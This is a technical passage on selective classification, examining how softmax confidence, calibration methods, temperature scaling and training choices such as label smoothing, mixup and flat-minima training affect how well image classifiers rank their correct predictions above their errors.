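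The confidence values do matter to a user who derives the threshold from the penalties for errors and abstentions. If the penalty for abstaining is a quarter of the penalty for an error, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 0.75. With the 1000th roots as confidences, the classifier would answer everything, including the group it gets right only 60% of the time. A user who picks the threshold on labelled data avoids this problem.

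Recalibration can help only one of the two share-price models from Galil and colleagues. Model B is miscalibrated, but it reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Changing these values to 1 and 0 removes its calibration error and reduces the mean squared error of its confidence from 0.16 to zero. Model A is calibrated, but it always reports 0.95, so no function of its confidence can rank its predictions. Its mean squared error is 0.0475, which is lower than B's before the change but higher than B's afterward.

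### What the calibration curve shows and what it hides

Write $S$ for the MSP and $q(s)$ for the accuracy among all predictions with an MSP of $s$:

$$q(s) = E[\eta_h(X)\mid S=s]$$

Reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against binned confidence, estimate this calibration curve. MSP gives the optimal ranking exactly when the curve never falls as $s$ rises and all inputs with the same MSP have the same correctness probability. These two conditions together are equivalent to the ordering condition in the previous section.

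A large enough labelled test set will show where accuracy falls as MSP rises, for example if predictions at 0.95 are right 70% of the time and predictions at 0.85 are right 80% of the time. A new map from scores to confidences can correct this. The curve of accuracy against MSP doesn't show differences among inputs with the same MSP, because it averages over them.

Marginal calibration means that $q(s)=s$. This rules out intervals where $q$ decreases, but inputs with the same MSP can still have different correctness probabilities. Suppose two equally large groups have an MSP of 0.8 and correctness probabilities of 1.0 and 0.6. A third group of the same size has an MSP and a correctness probability of 0.7. The ECE is zero, yet the group with a correctness probability of 0.6 ranks above the one with 0.7. At two-thirds coverage, selecting by MSP gives a selective risk of 0.20, while the best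 selector would accept the first and third groups and have a risk of 0.15. At one-third coverage, the best selector makes no errors, but selecting by MSP still gives a risk of 0.20 because the first two groups have the same MSP.

If the MSP is marginally calibrated, the selective risk equals one minus the average MSP of the accepted predictions. The risk is therefore at most $1-t$ at threshold $t$, and it never rises as the threshold goes up. This rules out the swapped ranking in the previous section, which did worse than answering everything.

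A marginally calibrated MSP is also optimal among selectors that use only its value. Such a selector can't distinguish inputs with the same MSP $s$, so it can only use their average correctness probability, $q(s)$. The exchange argument then applies with $q(s)$ in place of $\eta_h$, so it is best to accept the inputs with the highest $q(s)$, which under marginal calibration are those with the highest $s$. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a matching result for prediction losses. Among all functions of a score, its calibrated version has the lowest expected loss, for any loss that is minimized in expectation by predicting the true probability. To do better, a selector needs more information, such as the predicted class.

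Dey and colleagues separate what recalibration can fix from what it can't. Let $Y$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\tau$ be any map that recalibrates the MSP. Then

$$E[(\tau(S)-Y)^2] = E[\eta_h(1-\eta_h)] + E[\text{Var}(\eta_h\mid S)] + E[(\tau(S)-q(S))^2]$$

The first term is label noise. The middle term, the grouping loss, measures how much the probability of being correct varies among inputs with the same MSP. Only the last term depends on $\tau$. In the example with 1.0, 0.6 and 0.7, the three terms are 0.150, 0.027 and 0, so recalibration has nothing to correct even though the ranking is wrong.

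In their own, starker example, a language model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right on 80% of them, but it is wrong on every question where it confuses minutes with hours and on no others. The squared error of 0.16 is entirely grouping loss. A selector that recognised those questions could abstain on them and answer the other 80% without error. If the model had started with a confidence of 0.9, correcting it to 0.8 would have lowered the squared error only from 0.17 to 0.16.

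Errors of different sizes in different groups also produce inversions. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) describes two groups of inputs whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The scores are accurate in one group. In the other, the true probability is higher than the score by a fixed amount, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose that amount is 0.2 and the score is read as the chance that a prediction is right. A prediction scored 0.65 in the underrated group is right 85% of the time, yet it ranks below one scored 0.80 in the accurate group, which is right 80% of the time. If every input were underrated by 0.2, the order would be correct. If the groups are equally large, recalibrating them together raises these scores to 0.75 and 0.90, so the inversion remains.

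Fisch and colleagues want the accepted confidences to be accurate, so the selector in their example keeps the group with exact scores and rejects the other. This suits their purpose, which includes estimating a patient's risk of lung cancer. But it is the wrong choice for reducing errors, because the accepted predictions are right 50% of the time and the rejected ones 68%.

Grouping loss also appears in trained networks. *Beyond calibration* (2022) estimated it for image and language models and found that, even after recalibration, the probability of being correct differed substantially among inputs with the same confidence. For the image classifier ConvNeXt, the grouping loss was larger than the calibration loss. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) addresses the same problem and proposes reranking calibrated predictions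 by their estimated remaining risk.

A stricter condition, multicalibration, requires calibration within many subgroups at once. If one subgroup contained only the inputs with a correctness probability of 1.0, multicalibration would require their confidence to rise from 0.8 to 1.0. Rabanser and Papernot argue that a classifier is effectively multicalibrated if no second model can predict its mistakes better than its own confidence does. They add that such a classifier is close to the oracle, but that follows only if the labels have little noise.

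### How recalibration methods treat the order

Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function from the MSP to the observed accuracy. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that any threshold on the recalibrated score accepts the same inputs as some threshold on the MSP. Some MSP thresholds have no equivalent on the recalibrated score, because a flat step gives different MSPs the same score. Rabanser and Papernot write that isotonic regression leaves the accepted set unchanged, which holds only if the MSP cutoff doesn't fall inside a step. They also write that it reduces the approximation term in their bound, but that term depends only on the classifier and the accepted set, so it can't change if the accepted set doesn't.

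Ties from isotonic regression can lower selective risk. Suppose half of the predictions have an MSP of 0.95 and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have an MSP of 0.85 and are right 80% of the time. A non-decreasing map can't reverse their order, so isotonic regression gives both halves a confidence of 0.75. At half coverage, the original order has a selective risk of 0.30, while choosing randomly among the tied predictions gives 0.25 on average. A map that could decrease would rank the more accurate half first and achieve 0.20. Dey and colleagues use the term "pooling gap" for the squared error that remains because the map can't decrease.

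With unlimited data, pooling scores by isotonic regression never raises the selective risk. The method merges a range of scores only if the upper part of the range is no more accurate than the whole, so accepting at random within the range is at least as good as accepting the highest scores first. In a small calibration sample, however, measured accuracy can fall by chance where true accuracy rises, and merging those scores then discards a correct ordering. Breaking ties by the original MSP restores the entire original ranking, including its errors.

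Histogram binning sorts predictions into a few bins by confidence and replaces each confidence with its bin's accuracy. Suppose the MSP equals the correctness probability in each of the groups, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and one bin covers everything above 0.75. The top two groups then tie at 0.875. The ECE is still zero, but the selective risk at one-third coverage rises from 0.05 to 0.125. At two-thirds coverage the selective risk is unchanged, because the cutoff falls between bins.

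Binning can also reverse the order of two neighboring bins if the higher one turns out to be less accurate. Rabanser and Papernot describe binning as order-preserving in one passage, but in another they correctly warn that it destroys the order within bins. They suggest breaking ties with a little random noise, which lets the user reach any coverage. The original MSP is usually a better tiebreaker because it still helps identify which predictions in the bin are more likely to be correct.

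Vector scaling multiplies each class's logit by a separate weight and adds a separate offset, so it can reorder predictions even with two classes. In the previous section's example, "cat" predictions at 0.90 were right 70% of the time and "dog" predictions at 0.85 were right 80% of the time. Multiplying both logits by 0.568 and then adding 0.401 to the dog logit changes these confidences to 0.70 and 0.80, which corrects their order. But it also changes every "cat" prediction with an MSP below 0.67 to "dog". Vector scaling can therefore change the ranking, the classifier's accuracy, and the errors that the selector has to catch.

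### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one constant $T$. If $g_j$ is the gap between the top logit and the logit of another class $j$, the MSP becomes

$$\text{MSP}_T = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{-g_j/T}}$$

With two classes there is only one logit gap, $g$, and the MSP, $1/(1+e^{-g/T})$, rises with $g$ at every temperature $T$. Ranking by MSP is therefore the same as ranking by $g$, whatever the temperature.

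With three classes, changing the temperature can change the MSP ranking. Suppose the other two logits are 0.5 and 5 below the top logit on one input, and both are 1 below it on another. At $T=1$ the MSPs are 0.620 and 0.576, so the first input ranks higher. At $T=0.5$ they are 0.731 and 0.787, so the second ranks higher. The order changes at a temperature of about 0.72.

This is an exception to the rule that uniform overconfidence is harmless. Suppose the softmax outputs at $T=1$ are the true probabilities, but the network's logits are all twice as large as they should be, which is equivalent to setting $T=0.5$. The network is then overconfident on both inputs and ranks them wrongly. If the two inputs represent equally large groups, the selective risk at half coverage is 0.424 instead of 0.380. Dividing the doubled logits by 2 corrects both the confidences and the ranking. Applying the same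 increasing function to every MSP never changes the ranking, but multiplying every logit by the same factor can if there are more than two classes.

Changing the temperature can change the ranking: inputs with a clear lead over every rival tend to move up at lower temperatures, and inputs on which most classes are far behind tend to move up at higher ones. As $T$ approaches zero, the smallest gap dominates the sum in the formula, so the ranking approaches an ordering by the lead over the runner-up. At very high $T$, each term is close to $1-g_j/T$, so the ranking approaches an ordering by the sum of the gaps, or equivalently by how far the top logit lies above the average logit.

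*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images and four classes. At $T=1$, the softmax outputs are 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05 for image A; 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 for image B; and 0.38, 0.30, 0.26 and 0.06 for image C. The paper gives the MSPs at temperatures of 0.3, 1 and 3, and the images rank in a different order at each. A temperature of 0.2 produces a fourth order.

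| Temperature | MSP of A | MSP of B | MSP of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.643 | 0.914 | 0.686 | B, C, A |
| 0.3 | 0.594 | 0.771 | 0.575 | B, A, C |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.380 | A, B, C |
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.296 | 0.299 | A, C, B |

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how maximum softmax probability ranks inputs. It preserves the order of the classes within each input, so it never changes the predicted class, but a selector compares confidence across inputs. Tran and colleagues write that temperature scaling preserves the relative confidence ranking and so has no effect on selective prediction, and *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (2024) also states that it doesn't change the ranking by softmax score. Both statements hold in general only for two classes.

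Rabanser and Papernot correctly state that two inputs swap ranks at a temperature where their sums of $e^{-g_j/T}$ are equal. Each swap happens at an isolated temperature, but the new order lasts at least until the pair swaps again. So Rabanser and Papernot's conclusion that swaps require finely tuned logits and affect a vanishingly small subset of inputs doesn't follow. If one input has the larger lead over the runner-up and the other has the larger sum of gaps, the two must swap at some temperature, without any fine tuning. The effect on the ranking depends on how many pairs swap between $T=1$ and the temperature the user chooses.

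That number can be large at extreme temperatures. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), a temperature of about 15 lowered AUROC from 0.841 to 0.789. At the temperatures that calibration normally selects, Galil and colleagues found that AUROC improved for most of the image classifiers they tested. Theory guarantees an improvement only in special cases. If some temperature makes the softmax outputs equal to the true probabilities, that temperature gives the optimal ranking. Otherwise, the temperature that calibrates best may not give the best ranking.

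### Squared error and a bound on the damage

A score with a lower squared error can still give a worse ranking, contrary to what Tran and colleagues propose. Suppose two equally common inputs have correctness probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. Estimates of 0.84 and 0.86 rank the inputs wrongly, with a mean squared error of 0.0036 relative to those probabilities, while estimates of 0.5 and 0.4 rank them correctly despite an error of 0.16.

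The same problem affects their theorem about combining MSP with a second, learned estimate of correctness. They prove that if the errors of the two estimates overlap little enough, some fixed weighted average has a lower squared error than either one, and they infer that it ranks better than MSP. Suppose the true probabilities of being correct for the same two inputs are 0.9 and 0.8, the MSPs are 0.5 and 0.4, and the second estimates are 0.8 and 1.0. These numbers satisfy the theorem's condition. The average with the lowest squared error puts a weight of 0.2 on MSP and gives 0.74 and 0.88. Its mean squared error is 0.016, against 0.160 for MSP and 0.025 for the second estimate, but it reverses MSP's correct ranking of the two inputs.

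In another of their theorems, the weight can vary between inputs, and the best combination equals the correctness probability everywhere. This needs a further assumption, because a weighted average lies between the two numbers being averaged. For the first input, no average of 0.5 and 0.8 can reach 0.9. If training can also adjust the second estimate, the average can reach 0.9, but then the second estimate could reach it without MSP.

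Small errors in the correctness probabilities can do only limited damage to the ranking, though. Let $s$ be any score, and let $e = E\lvert s-\eta_h\rvert$ be its mean absolute error as an estimate of the correctness probability $\eta_h$. The ranking regret $R(c)$, which is the ranking term from the previous section, is the accuracy lost at coverage $c$ by accepting the highest-scoring inputs $A_c$ instead of the Bayes-optimal set $A_c^*$.

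Since $A_c$ contains the inputs with the highest scores, the total score over $A_c^*$ can't exceed the total over $A_c$. Writing $1_A$ for the function that is 1 on a set $A$ and 0 elsewhere, this means $E[s(1_{A_c^*}-1_{A_c})]\le 0$. Subtracting this quantity from the regret times $c$ can therefore only make it larger:

$$c\,R(c) = E[\eta_h(1_{A_c^*}-1_{A_c})] \le E[(\eta_h-s)(1_{A_c^*}-1_{A_c})] \le e$$

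The last step holds because $1_{A_c^*}-1_{A_c}$ is always −1, 0 or 1. Dividing by $c$ gives

$$R(c) \le \frac{e}{c}$$

For the estimates of 0.84 and 0.86, $e$ is 0.06, so the regret at half coverage is at most 0.12, and the actual regret is 0.10. The guarantee weakens as coverage falls because the estimation errors may be concentrated among the few accepted inputs. A mean error of 0.02 limits the regret to 4 percentage points at half coverage but only to 20 points at 10% coverage. If the estimation error is at most $\delta$ on every input, the regret is at most $2\delta$ at any coverage. AUGRC, which counts accepted misclassifications as a share of all inputs, exceeds its Bayes-optimal value by at most $e$.

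The mean absolute error is never larger than the square root of the mean squared distance, so reducing the squared distance lowers the upper bound on a score's regret from ranking inputs wrongly. A score with a lower bound can still have more regret than another score. For example, the estimates of 0.5 and 0.4 have a bound of 0.80 at half coverage but no regret.

Recalibration tightens the bound in such cases. The proof still holds if we replace $s$ with any non-decreasing function of it, because the accepted inputs still have the highest values. The regret is therefore at most the smallest mean error that any such function can achieve, divided by $c$. Mapping 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.4 to 0.8 reduces the bound to zero, and taking the 1000th root similarly undoes the 1000th power.

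ECE can't replace $e$ in this bound. Confidences that are too high cancel out those that are too low in the same bin, so the true ECE is never larger than $e$ and can be much smaller. In the example with correctness probabilities of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.7, the ECE is zero, $e$ is 0.133 and the regret at two-thirds coverage is 0.05.

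## Controlled training experiments: how wrong predictions come to rank above right ones

### Logits that keep growing

Most classifiers are trained with the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is $-\ln\sigma_y(z)$, where $z$ is the vector of logits and $\sigma_y(z)$ is the softmax output for the labelled class $y$. The loss reaches zero only if that output is exactly 1, which no finite logits can produce. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can therefore still lower its loss by scaling up its logits.

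Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used this to explain overconfidence in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, and their explanation has become the standard account. When they trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training, but the loss on test images rose because the network's probabilities got worse. Deeper and wider networks had a higher ECE, and a stronger penalty on large weights lowered it, though Guo and colleagues say they can't claim causality.

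Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and measured test loss separately for correctly classified and misclassified images. After epoch 150, the average test loss rose. The whole rise came from misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling.

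Doubling every logit can lower the loss on right predictions and raise it on wrong ones, so this pattern doesn't show that the network became more confident specifically in its mistakes. For example, with two classes, a right prediction's top logit might lead by 2 and a wrong one's by 1. Doubling the logits lowers the loss on the right prediction from 0.13 to 0.02 and raises the loss on the wrong one from 1.31 to 2.13. The MSP rises from 0.88 to 0.98 for the right prediction and from 0.73 to 0.88 for the wrong one, so the right prediction still ranks first.

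Multiplying all logits by one factor is equivalent to changing the temperature, and with more than two classes this can change the ranking. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, measured this effect for three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Even a temperature chosen on the test set raised AUROC by at most 0.0024. A temperature fitted on separate validation images lowered AUROC in all six cases, by up to 0.018, although Galil and colleagues had found gains for most of their ImageNet classifiers. The overall size of the logits therefore explains little of the ranking error in these networks.

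The ranking can change when logits grow by different amounts on different inputs. If a wrong prediction's lead grows from 1 to 5 while a right prediction's lead grows from 2 to 4, the wrong prediction ends up ranked higher, with an MSP of 0.993 against 0.982. Uneven growth is plausible because networks fit some inputs much better than others.

In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that AUROC fell in the last phases of training on CIFAR-10 while accuracy kept rising, which they called "reliable overfitting". AUROC also falls when a network corrects its low-confidence mistakes but keeps its high-confidence ones, so the drop doesn't prove that the ranking of any given pair of predictions got worse. Stopping training early gave a higher AUROC but much lower accuracy.

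### The extra gradient in label smoothing

The clearest evidence on how training damages the ranking comes from label smoothing, which replaces the usual all-or-nothing training label with a softer one. A share $\alpha$ of the probability is spread evenly over all $C$ classes:

$$L_{\text{LS}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{C}\Bigl[(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y]+\frac{\alpha}{C}\Bigr]\ln\sigma_k(z)$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and 1,000 classes, label smoothing sets the target to 0.9001 for the labelled class and 0.0001 for each of the others. It often improves accuracy and is so common in ImageNet training that some papers use it without mentioning it.

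A network that fitted these targets perfectly would rank its predictions in the same order as before. Its output for each class would be $(1-\alpha)$ times the true probability plus $\alpha/C$, so correctness probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80 would become MSPs of 0.8551 and 0.7201. Any harm to the ranking must therefore come from inputs the network fits imperfectly.

Xia and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradients. Averaged over the possible labels of an input $x$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit $z_k$ is

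$$\sigma_k(z) - P(Y=k\mid x)$$

With label smoothing, it becomes

$$\sigma_k(z) - (1-\alpha)\,P(Y=k\mid x) - \frac{\alpha}{C}$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves $\alpha P(Y=k\mid x)-\alpha/C$. For the top logit, $P(Y=k\mid x)$ is the correctness probability $\eta_h$, or one minus the probability of error, so the extra gradient is

$$\alpha\,\eta_h(x)-\frac{\alpha}{C} = \alpha\,(1-P_{\text{error}})-\frac{\alpha}{C}$$

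Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a positive extra gradient from label smoothing pushes the top logit down. With $\alpha=0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the extra gradient is 0.0899 for a prediction with a 10% chance of error and 0.0399 for one with a 60% chance. Label smoothing therefore pushes the top logit down more when the prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong.

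The full gradient still pushes the worse prediction's top logit down more than the better one's, but smoothing narrows the gap. Suppose both predictions have an MSP of 0.9. Plain cross-entropy leaves the first top logit alone, with a gradient of 0, and pushes the second down, with a gradient of 0.5. With smoothing, the gradients are 0.0899 and 0.5399, so the difference shrinks from 0.50 to 0.45. At $\alpha=0.3$ it would be 0.35. The effect on a trained network is hard to predict from the formula, because the logit gradient is only the first factor in each weight update.

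### What happened when only the smoothing changed

Xia and colleagues trained three kinds of network and changed only $\alpha$ between runs. ResNet-50 and ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, classified ImageNet photographs. DeepLabV3+ assigned a class to every pixel in street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. They kept image augmentation simple and avoided other methods that alter the labels. For ImageNet, they set aside 10,000 of the official validation images for tuning and evaluated on the other 40,000.

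Smoothing slightly lowered selective risk at high coverage but soon raised it as coverage fell, and larger values of $\alpha$ did more damage. On ImageNet, a user who tolerated an error rate of only 1% would have got almost no answers from any of the smoothed networks. In one street scene, both the plain and the smoothed network mistook part of the sidewalk for road, but the smoothed network was extremely confident about those pixels and the plain one was much less certain.

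Xia and colleagues mixed the 40,000 photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes to test the networks on inputs they should fit badly. At 10% coverage, each network classified only the 9,088 images to which it gave the highest MSP.

| $\alpha$ | ResNet-50 errors on photographs | ResNet-50 errors on sketches | ResNet-50 total | ViT-S/16 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 74 | 168 (1.8%) | 125 (1.4%) |
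| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 470 (5.2%) | 260 (2.9%) |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 774 (8.5%) | 357 (3.9%) |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 905 (10.0%) | 548 (6.0%) |

Smoothing lowered ResNet-50's overall error rate on the mixed set, but at $\alpha=0.3$ the network made more than five times as many errors on the tenth of images it was most confident about. Part of the increase came from accepting more sketches, 2,362 instead of 1,148. But the error rate also rose for both kinds of accepted images, from 1.2% to 3.8% on photographs and from 6.4% to 27.4% on sketches.

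Since only $\alpha$ differed and the rankings got worse as it increased, this is strong evidence that label smoothing causes bad rankings. Comparing ready-made networks couldn't establish that, because they differ in many ways at once.

Two further results support the gradient argument. Xia and colleagues also trained small networks on film reviews and on two sets of customer records, each with two classes. With $\alpha=0.6$, AURC was again worse, although accuracy was similar or better. Rescaling the logits uniformly can't change the ranking when there are only two classes, so smoothing must have changed the logits unevenly across inputs. The effect was weaker on the customer records, perhaps because simple data are easier to fit everywhere.

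The other result concerns right and wrong predictions with the same MSP. Their top logits were similar in the plain ResNet-50, but in the smoothed networks the wrong predictions tended to have a larger top logit, as the argument implies. The softmax discards this difference because adding a constant to all logits leaves its outputs unchanged, but logit normalisation can use it to repair the ranking.

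Besides failing to improve the ranking of correct predictions above incorrect ones, smoothing fails to improve the ranking of items by ambiguity. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) compares a model's uncertainty with disagreement among human annotators. Smoothing with $\alpha=0.2$ brought the predicted distributions closer to the human ones, lowering the KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175. But the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' was between 0.446 and 0.489 at every strength of smoothing, compared with 0.487 without it. Smoothing softens every label equally, so it gives the model no information about which items are ambiguous.

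Xia and colleagues also tried a negative $\alpha$, which might have reversed the harm done by a positive one, but they couldn't get training to run stably. A negative $\alpha$ gives the unlabelled classes targets below zero, so the loss falls without limit as their softmax outputs approach zero, and training has no minimum to settle at.

### Lower calibration error, worse ranking

Researchers use label smoothing and several other training methods to improve calibration. Zhu and colleagues (2022) tested whether these methods also help to catch errors, and found that most were useless or harmful.

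Mixup trains the network on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy loss by $(1-\sigma_y)^\gamma$, so examples that the network already fits well count for less. A third method penalizes large logits. These methods gave different results in 2024 experiments with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. The table shows averages over three runs, and its last column is calculated from the published accuracy, AURC and E-AURC.

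| Training method | Accuracy | AURC | AUROC | NAURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 94.30% | 0.0095 | 0.901 | 0.14 |
| Mixup | 94.69% | 0.0163 | 0.862 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 93.86% | 0.0259 | 0.814 | 0.40 |
| Focal loss | 93.87% | 0.0099 | 0.907 | 0.13 |
| Penalty on logits | 93.76% | 0.0131 | 0.882 | 0.18 |

Mixup made the classifier slightly more accurate but raised its AURC by about 70%. On CIFAR-100, mixup raised the same network's accuracy from 73.3% to 75.4% and improved its AURC from 0.0891 to 0.0874, but its E-AURC rose from 0.0497 to 0.0534. The ranking had become worse, and AURC hid this because it also reflects the gain in accuracy. For this reason, *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) uses E-AURC as its main measure. With DenseNet, another convolutional network, mixup hardly changed the ranking on CIFAR-100, so its effect depends on the network and the data.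 Xia and colleagues did not test mixup and left it for future work.

Focal loss harmed ranking much less than mixup did. In the 2022 runs on CIFAR-10, mixup lowered the 110-layer network's ECE from 0.041 to 0.030, but its AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.869. Focal loss lowered ECE further, to 0.016, and left AUROC at 0.907. It did somewhat worse on other networks, and in the 2024 runs it reduced the AUROC of a wide residual network from 0.931 to 0.922. Still, calibration can evidently improve a lot with little harm to ranking.

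The difference may come from the gradients, though neither paper tests this. According to Mukhoti and colleagues, focal loss multiplies the usual gradient by a factor that depends on the softmax output for the labelled class. With $\gamma=2$, the factor is about 0.60 at an output of 0.5 and about 0.03 at 0.9, so training on well-fitted examples slows down but still pushes that output up. Label smoothing pushes the output back down once it passes its target, which is 0.9001 in the earlier example.

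Zhu and colleagues offer the broader explanation that these methods lower confidence on all examples and so erase information about which ones are hard. They support this by showing that mixup and label smoothing improved the overall ECE but worsened the ECE of the right predictions. The worse ECE on right predictions is weak evidence, because lowering every confidence without changing the ranking would also cause it, and that wouldn't harm selection. Right predictions have an accuracy of 100% by definition, so their ECE is the amount by which their average confidence falls short of 1. The AUROC and AURC results are better evidence, and Zhu and colleagues report the same pattern on ImageNet with two larger networks.

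### A reply: calibration after training

Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, objected that suitable calibration can help detect errors. They argued that the usual calibration methods overcorrect and leave many networks underconfident, so people must check too many right answers. Their alternative adjusts the temperature for each class after training, depending on whether the network is overconfident or underconfident on that class.

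They tested it with ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, by discarding the least certain predictions and measuring accuracy on the rest. Only their method and ordinary temperature scaling beat the uncalibrated network. Label smoothing gave the highest accuracy when the system answered everything, but fell behind once it discarded 5% of the predictions.

Part of the objection concerns only the threshold, which a user can lower when every confidence is too low. Separate temperatures can also correct the order between classes, but the evidence for this is limited. Ao and colleagues show curves without a numerical summary, and they rank predictions by entropy, which depends on all the softmax outputs, rather than by MSP.

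Their result is also compatible with those of Zhu and colleagues. Both teams found that label smoothing, which changes what the network learns, made selection worse. Class temperatures work differently, by adjusting the outputs of a finished network. Zhu's team also wrote in 2022 that better calibration need not mean worse error detection.

### Training for flat minima

Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the labels alone and changes how training searches for good weights. It looks for a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. They reason that a right prediction with a large lead over the other classes should survive such changes, so flat minima should go with a wider gap in confidence between right and wrong predictions.

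The approach combines two existing methods, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and stochastic weight averaging (SWA). SAM first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights. SWA averages the weights from several points late in training.

In the 2024 paper, the combination raised the 110-layer network's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.901 to 0.941 and reduced its AURC from 0.0095 to 0.0053. Accuracy rose only from 94.30% to 94.36%, so nearly all of the gain came from better ranking. ECE fell from 0.038 to 0.0045. SAM alone did slightly better on CIFAR-10 in both AURC and AUROC. On CIFAR-100, the combination raised AUROC from 0.849 to 0.874.

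CRL, a rival method, trains the network's confidence on each training example to follow how often the network has classified that example correctly. It reached an AUROC of 0.936 in the CIFAR-10 comparison. The gains from flat minima were smaller on Tiny-ImageNet, where AUROC rose from 0.865 to 0.869 with an 18-layer network and from 0.862 to 0.877 with ResNet-50.

The experimental results are stronger than the theory behind them. Zhu and colleagues cite a bound that links flatness to the expected error rate, but a lower error rate doesn't guarantee a better ranking. SAM also doesn't protect a network against label smoothing. Xia and colleagues used SAM in all their ViT-S/16 runs, and label smoothing still more than doubled the number of accepted errors on the mixture of photographs and sketches.

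*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) compares several versions of adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered to mislead it, on CIFAR-10 under four kinds of data augmentation. With basic augmentation, the two existing methods with the highest accuracy under attack had comparatively poor AUGRC under attack. At a fixed AUROC, AUGRC always improves as accuracy rises, so if the more accurate of two networks has the worse AUGRC, its ranking must also be worse.

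### From simple recipes to released models

Xia and colleagues kept their training recipes simple to isolate the effect of label smoothing. Released models often combine label smoothing with mixup and other methods, which may increase or reduce the harm it does to the ranking. The controlled experiments show that label smoothing can worsen a ranking, but they don't show how much of a particular released model's ranking error it caused.

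Public training code makes label smoothing a plausible cause of poor ranking. Xia and colleagues found it in the recipes for EfficientNet, DeiT, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt, all image classifiers that rank their errors poorly in surveys by Galil and colleagues and by Cattelan and Silva. Some of the best-ranking vision transformers in Galil and colleagues' survey are apparent counterexamples because the survey lists them as trained with label smoothing, but Xia and colleagues found no confirmation of this in the original papers or code.

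## Surveys of trained image classifiers: how often the ranking fails and what repairs it

Public software libraries offer hundreds of pretrained ImageNet classifiers. Researchers can run them on the same test images and compare how well MSP ranks each one's predictions.

### The range among 523 classifiers

In 2023, Galil and colleagues measured AUROC for 523 classifiers from two libraries, torchvision and timm. It ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85, and was almost uncorrelated with accuracy. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree and −1 when they are opposite, was 0.03.

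One vision transformer reached a selective accuracy of 99% while answering on 47% of the images, and 95% while answering on 80%. No other kind of network could answer on more than 30% at 99% selective accuracy. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a convolutional network with the lowest AUROC of all, couldn't reach 95% at any coverage, although it was right on 85.6% of all images. As the threshold went up, its error rate fell to about 5% and then rose again.

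EfficientNet-V2-XL beats a weaker transformer, ViT-B/32-SAM, on both accuracy and AURC, yet ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% selective accuracy at every coverage below 50%. A user with a 5% error limit who chose between them by accuracy or AURC would pick EfficientNet-V2-XL, which can't meet that limit.

The correlation was near zero overall but strong within some families of networks, positive in some and negative in others. More accurate models tended to rank their predictions better among 31 vision transformers (correlation 0.84), but worse among 15 versions of EfficientNet-V2 (−0.70). Calibration was also an unreliable guide to ranking, since a lower ECE generally went with a higher AUROC but went with a lower one in XCiT, a family of transformers.

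### Distillation

Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed only in one training method. The most helpful method was distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the softmax outputs of a teacher network. It almost always raised AUROC, and it improved ECE more than the other methods did.

Students often ranked their predictions better than their teachers did. In one set of pairs, the teacher was the original network and the student was a pruned copy, with some parts removed. The pruned copies still did better overall, though they tended to improve on either AUROC or ECE but not both. Pruning without distillation brought no improvement, so the benefit seems to come from distillation.

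Galil and colleagues don't settle the reason. One possibility is that a teacher's outputs, unlike smoothed labels, carry information about which images are ambiguous. But that doesn't easily explain why students improve on teachers with poor rankings.

More training data helped much less. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of photographs, lowered AUROC slightly in most of the matched comparisons. Plex L, a large transformer pretrained on four billion images and designed for good uncertainty estimates, had an AUROC of 0.877. The best model in the survey, ViT-L/16-384, reached 0.885 with fewer parameters and far less data.

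### Temperatures above and below 1

For each classifier, Galil and colleagues fitted a temperature on 5,000 images by minimising the cross-entropy loss, then evaluated it on the other 45,000. AUROC improved for most classifiers. Most of the gap between the worst families and the middling ones disappeared, but the order of the families changed little.

The classifiers whose ranking improved tended to receive a temperature below 1, while those given a temperature above 1 tended to get worse. A temperature below 1 makes the softmax outputs more extreme, so the fitting procedure chooses it for networks whose confidences are too low. The improved classifiers were therefore mostly underconfident in the absolute sense.

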